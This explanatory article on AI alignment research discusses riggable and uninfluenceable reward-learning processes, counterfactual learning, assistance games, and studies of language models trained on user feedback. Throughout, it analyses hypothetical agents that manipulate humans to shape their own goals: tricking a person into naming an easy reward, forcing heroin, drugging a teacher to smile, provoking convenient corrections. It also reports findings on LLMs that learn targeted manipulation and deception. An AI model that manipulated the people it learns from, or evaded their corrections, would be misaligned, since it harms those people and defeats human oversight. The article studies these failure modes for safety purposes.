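Armstrong and colleagues also give an algebraic repair, which guarantees only that the process is unriggable. In their example, action a always leads to the reward function R, while action a′ leads to R or R′ with equal probability, depending on what the agent observes. With a as the default, the counterfactual process returns R in every case. The algebraic repair instead adds a correction after a′, so the two possible results become 3/2·R − 1/2·R′ and 1/2·R + 1/2·R′. These average to R, so the agent can't shift its expected reward function, but its observations still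 affect which reward function it learns. The drawback is that the first of these reward functions puts a negative weight on R′, and nobody had proposed it as a goal.

### The gridworld experiment

Armstrong and colleagues compared the two kinds of learning in a grid four squares wide and three high. The agent starts in the middle row, with its father one square to the west and its mother two squares to the east. Money lies one square to the north and a stethoscope one square to the south. Reaching the money gives a reward of 10 under R_B, and reaching the stethoscope gives a reward of 1 under R_D. Both reward functions subtract 0.1 every turn. The episode ends when the agent reaches either object or walks into a wall.

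The "standard" agent uses the original process ρ and adopts the career named by the first parent it visits. Unlike the child in the earlier examples, it may ask nobody, in which case the odds stay even. The "counterfactual" agent uses ρ_π. Its default policy is to go east three times, which takes it to its mother and then into the wall, so the correct career for this agent is the one its mother would name.

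The researchers trained both agents by Q-learning, which estimates by trial and error how much reward each action leads to in each state. Each of the 36 states combined one of the twelve squares with one of three beliefs (R_B, R_D or even odds). The researchers ran the training 1,000 times for each setup. The table gives the value of the best policy for each agent. The last column rescores the standard agent's policy by the mother's answer.

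| What the agent knows at the start | Counterfactual agent | Standard agent, by its own process | Standard agent, by the mother's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother says banker, father says doctor | 9.9 | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| Both say doctor | 0.9 | 4.9 | −0.1 |
| All four environments equally likely | 5.0 | 5.2 | 2.45 |
| Parents agree, either answer equally likely | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

When the agent knows that its mother would say "banker" and its father "doctor", the counterfactual agent goes straight to the money in one turn. The standard agent has to visit its mother first, because ρ assigns R_B probability 1 only after she has answered. The trip takes five turns and lowers its reward by an extra 0.4 under either reward function, so the standard agent again sacrifices reward with certainty.

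When both parents would say "doctor", the counterfactual agent fetches the stethoscope for a reward of 0.9. The standard agent refuses to ask. As long as it hears no answer, the money counts at half weight, so it goes north and scores ½ · 10 − 0.1 = 4.9 by its own process. Its score is −0.1 by the answer it knows it would have received. The process is riggable here because the agent can choose not to ask. In the earlier version of the example, the child had to ask someone and could not have avoided this answer.

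When all four environments are equally likely, the standard agent visits its father because he is closer. Asking him and then fetching the right object takes three turns, compared with five for the mother, so the average reward is 5.2 instead of 5.0. But the parents disagree half the time, and the agent then fetches the wrong object and gets −0.3. Its true average is (9.7 + 0.7 − 0.3 − 0.3)/4 = 2.45. It would have done better to go for the money without asking anyone, which averages 4.9 by either standard. Even for the counterfactual agent, asking averages only 0.1 more than this gamble.

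When the parents always agree, the father's answer reveals the mother's. The two learning processes are then the same, and both agents ask the father.

The mother's answer is correct only because the researchers made asking her the default. If they had made asking the father the default, the standard agent would have been right to visit him in the third setup. So the numbers measure how well each agent serves the goal that the default defines. The experiment illustrates the pathologies well, and its numbers are small enough to check by hand. But the researchers gave the counterfactual agent a correct list of possible environments from the start, so the experiment doesn't test whether an agent could work out for itself what the default policy would have led to.

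### Choosing the default policy

The simplest default is to do nothing, which a comment on *Simplified explanation of stratification* describes as "turn yourself off and do nothing". This works in the envelope example, where people will write down a reward without the agent's help, but it would fail in the gridworld. An agent that asks nobody leaves the odds even in every environment, so even odds would become the correct answer by definition, and the counterfactual agent would go for the money whatever its parents thought.

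If the agent has trouble reasoning about an action it knows it will not take, Armstrong suggests using an outside event that would have prevented anyone from turning the agent on. The agent then reasons about a hypothetical change in the world rather than in its own decision.

A default that only learns can reveal much more. An agent with such a default pursues the values it would have found if finding them had been its only goal. The "obsessive learning policy" was attractive because it separates learning a goal from benefiting from it. But a policy that cares only about learning could be dangerous to carry out. In Armstrong's extreme example, the default policy takes people apart to see what they prefer. The agent doesn't have to follow its default, however. If the preferences found this way would clearly condemn the procedure, the agent leaves people intact and tries to deduce what it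 would have found.

This reassurance holds only if the harmful procedure is still bad according to the preferences that emerge from it, which is doubtful if the procedure distorts them. The agent must also know enough about the likely result before it acts. A default is easier to defend if the agent could safely carry it out, as it could with the visit to the mother.

Some hypothetical outcomes may be impossible to find out. For example, a running agent can never observe what people would have written if nobody had turned it on. It can only infer this from other evidence, and if that evidence doesn't settle the question, it has to act on a mixture of the reward functions that are still possible. Another commenter on the same post noted that the scheme assumes the agent can make observations that provide evidence about the right goal.

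Counterfactual equivalence makes this problem worse. A child that can ask only one parent has the same chance of hearing each answer whether its parents always agree or answer independently. But the father's answer determines the correct career only if they always agree, and is no evidence about it if they answer independently. The child can't tell from one answer which case it is in, so its conclusion about what the mother would have said depends on its prior.

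### Counterfactual reward modelling

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2019) describes a closely related design called counterfactual reward modelling. Armstrong and colleagues cite it as section 4.6, its number in the August 2019 version. The default is a "safe policy", which designers might train to a subhuman level of competence in an isolated simulation. The agent predicts what feedback people would have given if it had followed this policy. A simple reward model infers a reward function from the predicted feedback, and the agent judges its real actions by that function.

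In one example, an agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area on a grid. An expert gives feedback that rewards diamonds and penalises rocks, while a fool gives feedback that rewards both. The agent has explored the whole grid and met both people, but the safe policy would have kept to the left half, where only the expert is within reach. The agent concludes that the feedback would have come from the expert, so it collects diamonds. What it learned from exploring the rest of the grid still improves its predictions.

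Everitt and Hutter contrast this with a design they call uninfluenceable reward modelling, in which the agent treats all feedback as evidence about a fixed but unseen reward function. Both designs are uninfluenceable under Armstrong's definition. Uninfluenceable reward modelling needs a correct rule for how likely each piece of feedback is, given the true reward function, including feedback the agent has tampered with. If the rule treats the expert and the fool as equally credible, the agent may ask both and average their answers. The counterfactual design can take its imagined feedback at face value, because the safe policy would not have tampered with it. In a later version of the paper, Everitt and Hutter add that an agent can learn to predict this feedback from experience, provided that whatever produces it works the same way in the real and imagined courses of events. The agent could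 not learn the other design's rule this way, because it never observes the true reward function.

They also note that counterfactual learning resembles a proposal by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which people write down their values and hide them in an envelope, and the AI tries to infer what they wrote. Armstrong's counterfactual oracle applies the same idea to predictions. It is a question-answering system whose training randomises whether anyone reads its answer.

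A counterfactual can still go wrong if it changes only some of the things the agent influences. Ryan Carey and others had proposed that a system for recommending posts should predict what users would click on if their opinions had not changed. In *Counterfactual control incentives*, Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman test this kind of design on a mobile game that chooses opponents for new players. Losing to someone with a flashy, expensive sword can convince a player to buy one, even though a plain sword works just as well. The designer might have the system predict purchases as if the player's ranking of the swords had stayed the same. But the match also changes what the player knows about the game. If the knowledge and the ranking tend to change together, a player with the new knowledge and the old ranking is improbable, and the system can learn to behave as though it were manipulating the ranking.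 The 2020 construction avoids this by replacing the agent's whole policy from the first turn, so that everything the person would have seen, learned and said changes together.

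## Why an uninfluenceable learner can still do harm

The counterfactual construction makes any learning process uninfluenceable, including a bad one. The goal then depends only on the environment, but the definition doesn't restrict how.

### Learning the wrong thing

Armstrong had pointed out this limit in 2018, in *Reward function learning*, using his example of a robot that can ask an adult or an infant whether to cook or wash. Learning what the adult wants and doing it is uninfluenceable. Never learning anything is also uninfluenceable, because the rule η can give the reward functions the same probabilities in every environment. Learning what the adult wants and doing the opposite qualifies too, because swapping the two reward functions in η produces another rule of the same kind. Asking the infant also qualifies if the infant's answer is settled in advance. Armstrong concluded that designers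 must know exactly what a learning process leads the agent to learn, as well as the process's formal properties.

Counterfactual learning has the same weakness. If the default policy is to visit the infant, the infant's answer is correct by definition. If the original process reverses the adult's answer, the counterfactual process reverses it too.

In *Learning and manipulating learning*, Armstrong argues that the property is still worth studying because "how to learn" comes before "what to learn". Designers should check that the agent is learning some fact about the world before asking whether it is the right fact. Even that first check requires more than labelling a process "asking a parent". Armstrong and colleagues note that "asking" and "parent" need definitions, which may require solving the symbol grounding problem of how symbols get connected to the things they stand for.

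Koen Holtman, who has worked on similar safety designs, went further in a comment on *Learning and manipulating learning*. Suppose a reward function measures how much the agent's human teacher smiles, and the learning process gives it probability 1 after every history. The process is unriggable, but the agent has a strong incentive to inject the teacher with a drug that causes smiling. Holtman liked the aim of defining provable safety properties, and he thought unriggability might still be worth having. But he judged the paper's mathematical approach "most likely a dead end", because it leaves the teacher's mind directly exposed to a powerful optimiser. He suggested adding constraints that separate the teacher's mental state from the rest of the environment.

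Armstrong did not reply to the comment, but he had already conceded much of the point in an earlier post, *Reward functions and updating assumptions can hide a multitude of sins*. He considers a single reward function that counts cakes if the human says "cake" and deaths if the human says "death". An agent that is certain of this function has nothing left to learn, so it has no learning process to rig. Yet it will trick the human into saying "death", just as a riggable agent would. More realistic reward functions can create the same incentive. An AI that may operate on a patient only with the patient's consent has a reason to get that consent by any means that works.

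The same substitution is possible for every riggable process. We can give probability 1 to the combined reward function R^ρ, which the agent was already maximising in effect. The new process is constant and therefore uninfluenceable, but the agent behaves as before. So Holtman is right that uninfluenceability does not rule out any behaviour by itself.

Calling uninfluenceability a "dead end" still seems too strong. Holtman's agent drugs its teacher because someone gave it a bad reward function. In a riggable process, the agent may manipulate people to get the easiest reward function even when every candidate is sensible. Uninfluenceability removes that motive, which is worth doing if the reward functions are good.

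### Values that form while the agent is asking

An uninfluenceable process needs a fact for the agent to discover. A commenter on Armstrong's 2017 post defining the property questioned whether human values are such a fact.

The commenter first imagined how optimists such as Stuart Russell and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who work on machines that learn human values, would respond. They would see no need for a new formalism, since existing methods such as inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from behaviour, already treat a person's true values as settled at the start. The commenter then answered as a pessimist that people construct their ultimate values by reflecting over time, so a model in which those values come first and cause the behaviour will learn the wrong values. The machine would have to interpret people instead, and somehow do so without influencing the result.

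Armstrong replied that almost all learning processes involving human interaction have problems with bias and influence. He thought cooperative inverse reinforcement learning was unbiased in principle but not in practice, for reasons much like the pessimist's.

The discussion then turned to the difference between narrow and ambitious values. Narrow values, such as having a nice time now or staying in control of one's AI systems, plausibly exist from the start. Ambitious values, about how the universe should go in the long run, probably do not yet exist in enough detail to act on. Another commenter objected that all these values are already implicit in the algorithm that the brain runs, and asked why people would care about the outcome of long reflection if they did not value it already. The reply was that the algorithm produces both people's behaviour now and, through later reflection, their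 ambitious values, so those values cannot cause the behaviour from which a machine would infer them. Caring about the reflection, on this view, is itself a narrow value. This seems right, and it means that a machine could not simply infer ambitious values from what people do now, even if those values were implicit in the brain.

Counterfactual learning avoids part of the problem because it needs only a fact about which values would emerge under the default policy, so the values don't have to exist at the start. But Armstrong acknowledged in the same discussion that ambitious values are "much more floppy" than narrow ones, because they depend more on the details of the counterfactual. If reflection creates values, whoever chooses the default policy also influences which values emerge.

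In the comments on *Reward function learning*, Armstrong explains why asking people what they want does not solve the problem. When an AI asks someone about their preferences, both learn something, and the person also forms new preferences. Armstrong considered these new preferences essential, because existing ones are messy, contradictory and incomplete. But the AI can also manipulate people as they form them, and he saw no clear line between manipulating people and helping them sort out what they want.

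A commenter proposed having the AI ask whichever questions would be most informative, without predicting how its questions might change the answers. Armstrong replied that a series of questions might lead someone to request a lobotomy and a life of drugged pleasure, which would be very informative. The commenter answered that a reply the AI can foresee carries little information, and that an AI that respects conservation of expected evidence can never expect its questions to shift its estimates in a particular direction. Armstrong pointed out that this was his definition of "unriggable". The problem arises when designers program the AI to treat a human's "yes" as an endorsement rather than as information.

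*Reward functions and updating assumptions can hide a multitude of sins* gives two cases that show how hard it is to separate acceptable from harmful influence on a person's tastes. In the first, someone who feels sick at the thought of eating strawberries correctly says they would not enjoy them. The AI knows that strawberries would become their favourite food after a few tries, and talks them into trying some. This seems fine, but the same steps are alarming if we replace strawberries with heroin. Forbidding the AI to change anyone's tastes would not help, because people also want to be free to learn and change. Allowing argument and forbidding force would not be enough either, since the two may work almost equally well for a sufficiently powerful AI.

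Armstrong thinks the AI needs *bridging assumptions*, rules for what a person's behaviour implies about their preferences. If someone orders Sichuan hot pot, praises it, recommends it to friends and comes back for more, they probably like it. But the same behaviour is weak evidence if they owe money to the mobster who owns the restaurant. It is also weaker, for different reasons, if the owner is their boss, probation officer or child. The assumptions would have to include people's own judgements about what separates the strawberries from the heroin. In *How should AIs update a prior over human preferences?*, Armstrong argues that a prior over preferences is therefore of little use, since nearly all of the problem lies in how to update it.

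### Assistance games

In an assistance game, a human and a machine share a reward function that only the human knows. The standard version is cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which the machine infers the reward function from the human's behaviour. Rohin Shah argued that a machine playing such a game optimally cannot rig its learning. The game fixes the true reward function at the start, and the machine maximises the reward it expects under its prior. To play optimally, it must therefore treat the human's behaviour as evidence and obey conservation of expected evidence.

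Shah traced rigging to a different design, in which an "estimator" infers the reward by a fixed rule and a "controller" learns to act so that the inferred reward is high. The controller can learn facts that the estimator lacks and use them to trick it. A comment on *Why we want unbiased learning processes* gives a numerical example in which an agent can either give someone heroin or ask first.

| Action | What the agent sees | Resulting reward for giving heroin | Resulting reward for asking |
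|---|---|---|---|
| Give heroin | Ecstasy | 5 | 7 |
| Ask first | Refusal | −1 | 1 |

Asking is better under both of the resulting reward functions. But the agent compares the 5 it would get for giving heroin with the 1 it would get for asking, so it gives the heroin. The commenter found it odd that the agent knows how each action will change its beliefs. A consistent Bayesian reasoner that could foresee both reactions would already have taken them into account.

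In response, Armstrong supposed that the controller and the estimator both correctly predict that the person would refuse heroin if asked first but would want it after being forced to take it. An assistance game assumes that people know their own reward function and are trying to convey it, so the machine must find a reward function that fits both responses. One candidate makes heroin bad for people who were asked first and good for people who were forced. If the machine comes to favour that candidate, the controller and the estimator will agree on forcing heroin on the person, without either manipulating the other. Armstrong argued that being Bayesian makes this worse, because a cruder machine could disregard anything people say after being forced, while a Bayesian one has to explain it, even if it has only predicted the reaction.

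Charlie Steiner suggested that people in an assistance game could protect themselves by telling the machine what they want. Armstrong agreed that this makes the game slightly safer. But a machine that can predict everything a person would say learns nothing new from hearing "don't give me heroin", and its conclusions still depend on the bridging assumptions.

Shah accepted most of this because his claim had been narrower. A bad prior or a bad model of the human can cause harm, but the harm does not come from rigging. A comment on *How should AIs update a prior over human preferences?* describes a machine built on the assumption that people are roughly rational. It might give someone heroin to find out whether they like it, conclude that they love it, and then supply much more. The machine would have learned the wrong thing without trying to rig anything. Armstrong later added a note to his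 post saying he seemed to have misunderstood Shah.

Armstrong's counterexample helps to show that Shah's argument requires the agent to have a good model of how its programmer answers. The agent in the example starts with even odds on cake and death and believes whatever its programmer says. It has no model of how likely the programmer is to say "death" when cake is correct, so the answer sets its goal, and the agent can produce whichever answer it likes. With a good model, it would learn nothing from an answer it had forced.

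Armstrong and Shah agreed that a machine cannot rig something beyond its influence. An assistance game puts the reward function beyond the machine's influence by assuming that the function stays fixed. Shah granted that people who learn new preferences pose a challenge that assistance games "don't even come close to addressing". Armstrong added that calling a reward function fixed excludes very little. One fixed function can reward food only when a person is hungry, and another can reward heroin only after the first dose.

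### Corrections that the agent provokes

Learning from people is attractive largely because they can correct the agent when it goes wrong. But *Reward function learning* warns that anything involving human feedback is generally influenceable and riggable. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge in their conclusion that a learning process that people can modify at run time "will almost certainly be riggable". Designers who want an uninfluenceable process must therefore settle a great deal rigorously in advance.

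To keep the agent from influencing its own goal, the counterfactual construction ignores some corrections. In a 2016 post on stratification, Armstrong considers people who write down a goal for an AI and later change their minds. The change counts only if it would also have happened under the default, so a change they make only because they see the AI behaving badly is ignored.

Suppose a household robot's default is to wait an hour for its owner, who would then say "cook". The robot predicts this and starts cooking at once. It fills the kitchen with smoke, and the owner shouts at it to stop and tidy instead. There would have been no smoke under the default, so the owner would still have said "cook", and the robot keeps cooking. The owner has learned something true about what cooking involves, but the robot can use the shout only as evidence of what the owner would have said under the default.

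If the robot obeyed every such correction, it could provoke the ones that suited it. Armstrong suspected that it might be fundamentally hard to tell whether an AI is manipulating people or they are learning from its behaviour. A causal diagram probably cannot distinguish the two, since in both cases the AI's action changes what people think and so changes the goal.

One commenter suggested that an AI is helping people learn if it brings them sooner to the conclusion they would have reached without it. After talking to Armstrong, the commenter gathered that he instead meant that people might reach a different and better conclusion because of the AI. This would not count as learning under the commenter's test, and the commenter was not sure that it was desirable. In 2018 Armstrong was willing to accept a little rigging in exchange for other good qualities, and he suggested that researchers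 look for ways to measure and control it.

### Later work on influenceable preferences

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, study people whose reward functions change, partly because of what an AI does. They use their own definitions and do not cite the 2020 paper. They call a situation "uninfluenceable" if no policy would make a person's reward function develop differently than it would if the AI did nothing, whereas Armstrong applies the word to a learning process. One of the eight objectives they compare resembles counterfactual learning, because it judges each step by the reward function the person would have had at that point without the AI. It fails in the case of Derek, who wants to be a poet but would be unhappy as one. Left alone, he would keep the ambition without acting on it, so the AI pushes him into becoming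 a poet and he comes to hate it. Carroll and colleagues find that all eight objectives either allow undesirable influence or are impractically cautious. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) also uses a baseline policy, which in education might be a human tutor, but as the reference point for its own measure of influence. It limits how far and how fast a system may move someone's preferences away from where the baseline would have taken them.

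Experiments on language models are relevant to the problem, but they do not settle whether a learning process is riggable in Armstrong's sense. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) trains models on feedback from simulated users and argues that the results matter if even a small fraction of real users would reward harmful behaviour. *Moloch's Bargain* (2025) optimises models to win over simulated audiences and warns that such models could increasingly shape people's preferences. It leaves open whether real audiences would have the same effect on training, since they can penalise fabrications. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) generates several replies with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and selects those rated highest by a preference model, which is trained to score how good a reply is. A standard preference model sometimes chose replies that could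 disempower the user when harmless alternatives in that respect were available, although it did not favour them as strongly as raw user feedback seemed to. The paper cautions that training on such a model may not reliably reduce the risk if its data mainly record how satisfied people are in the moment.
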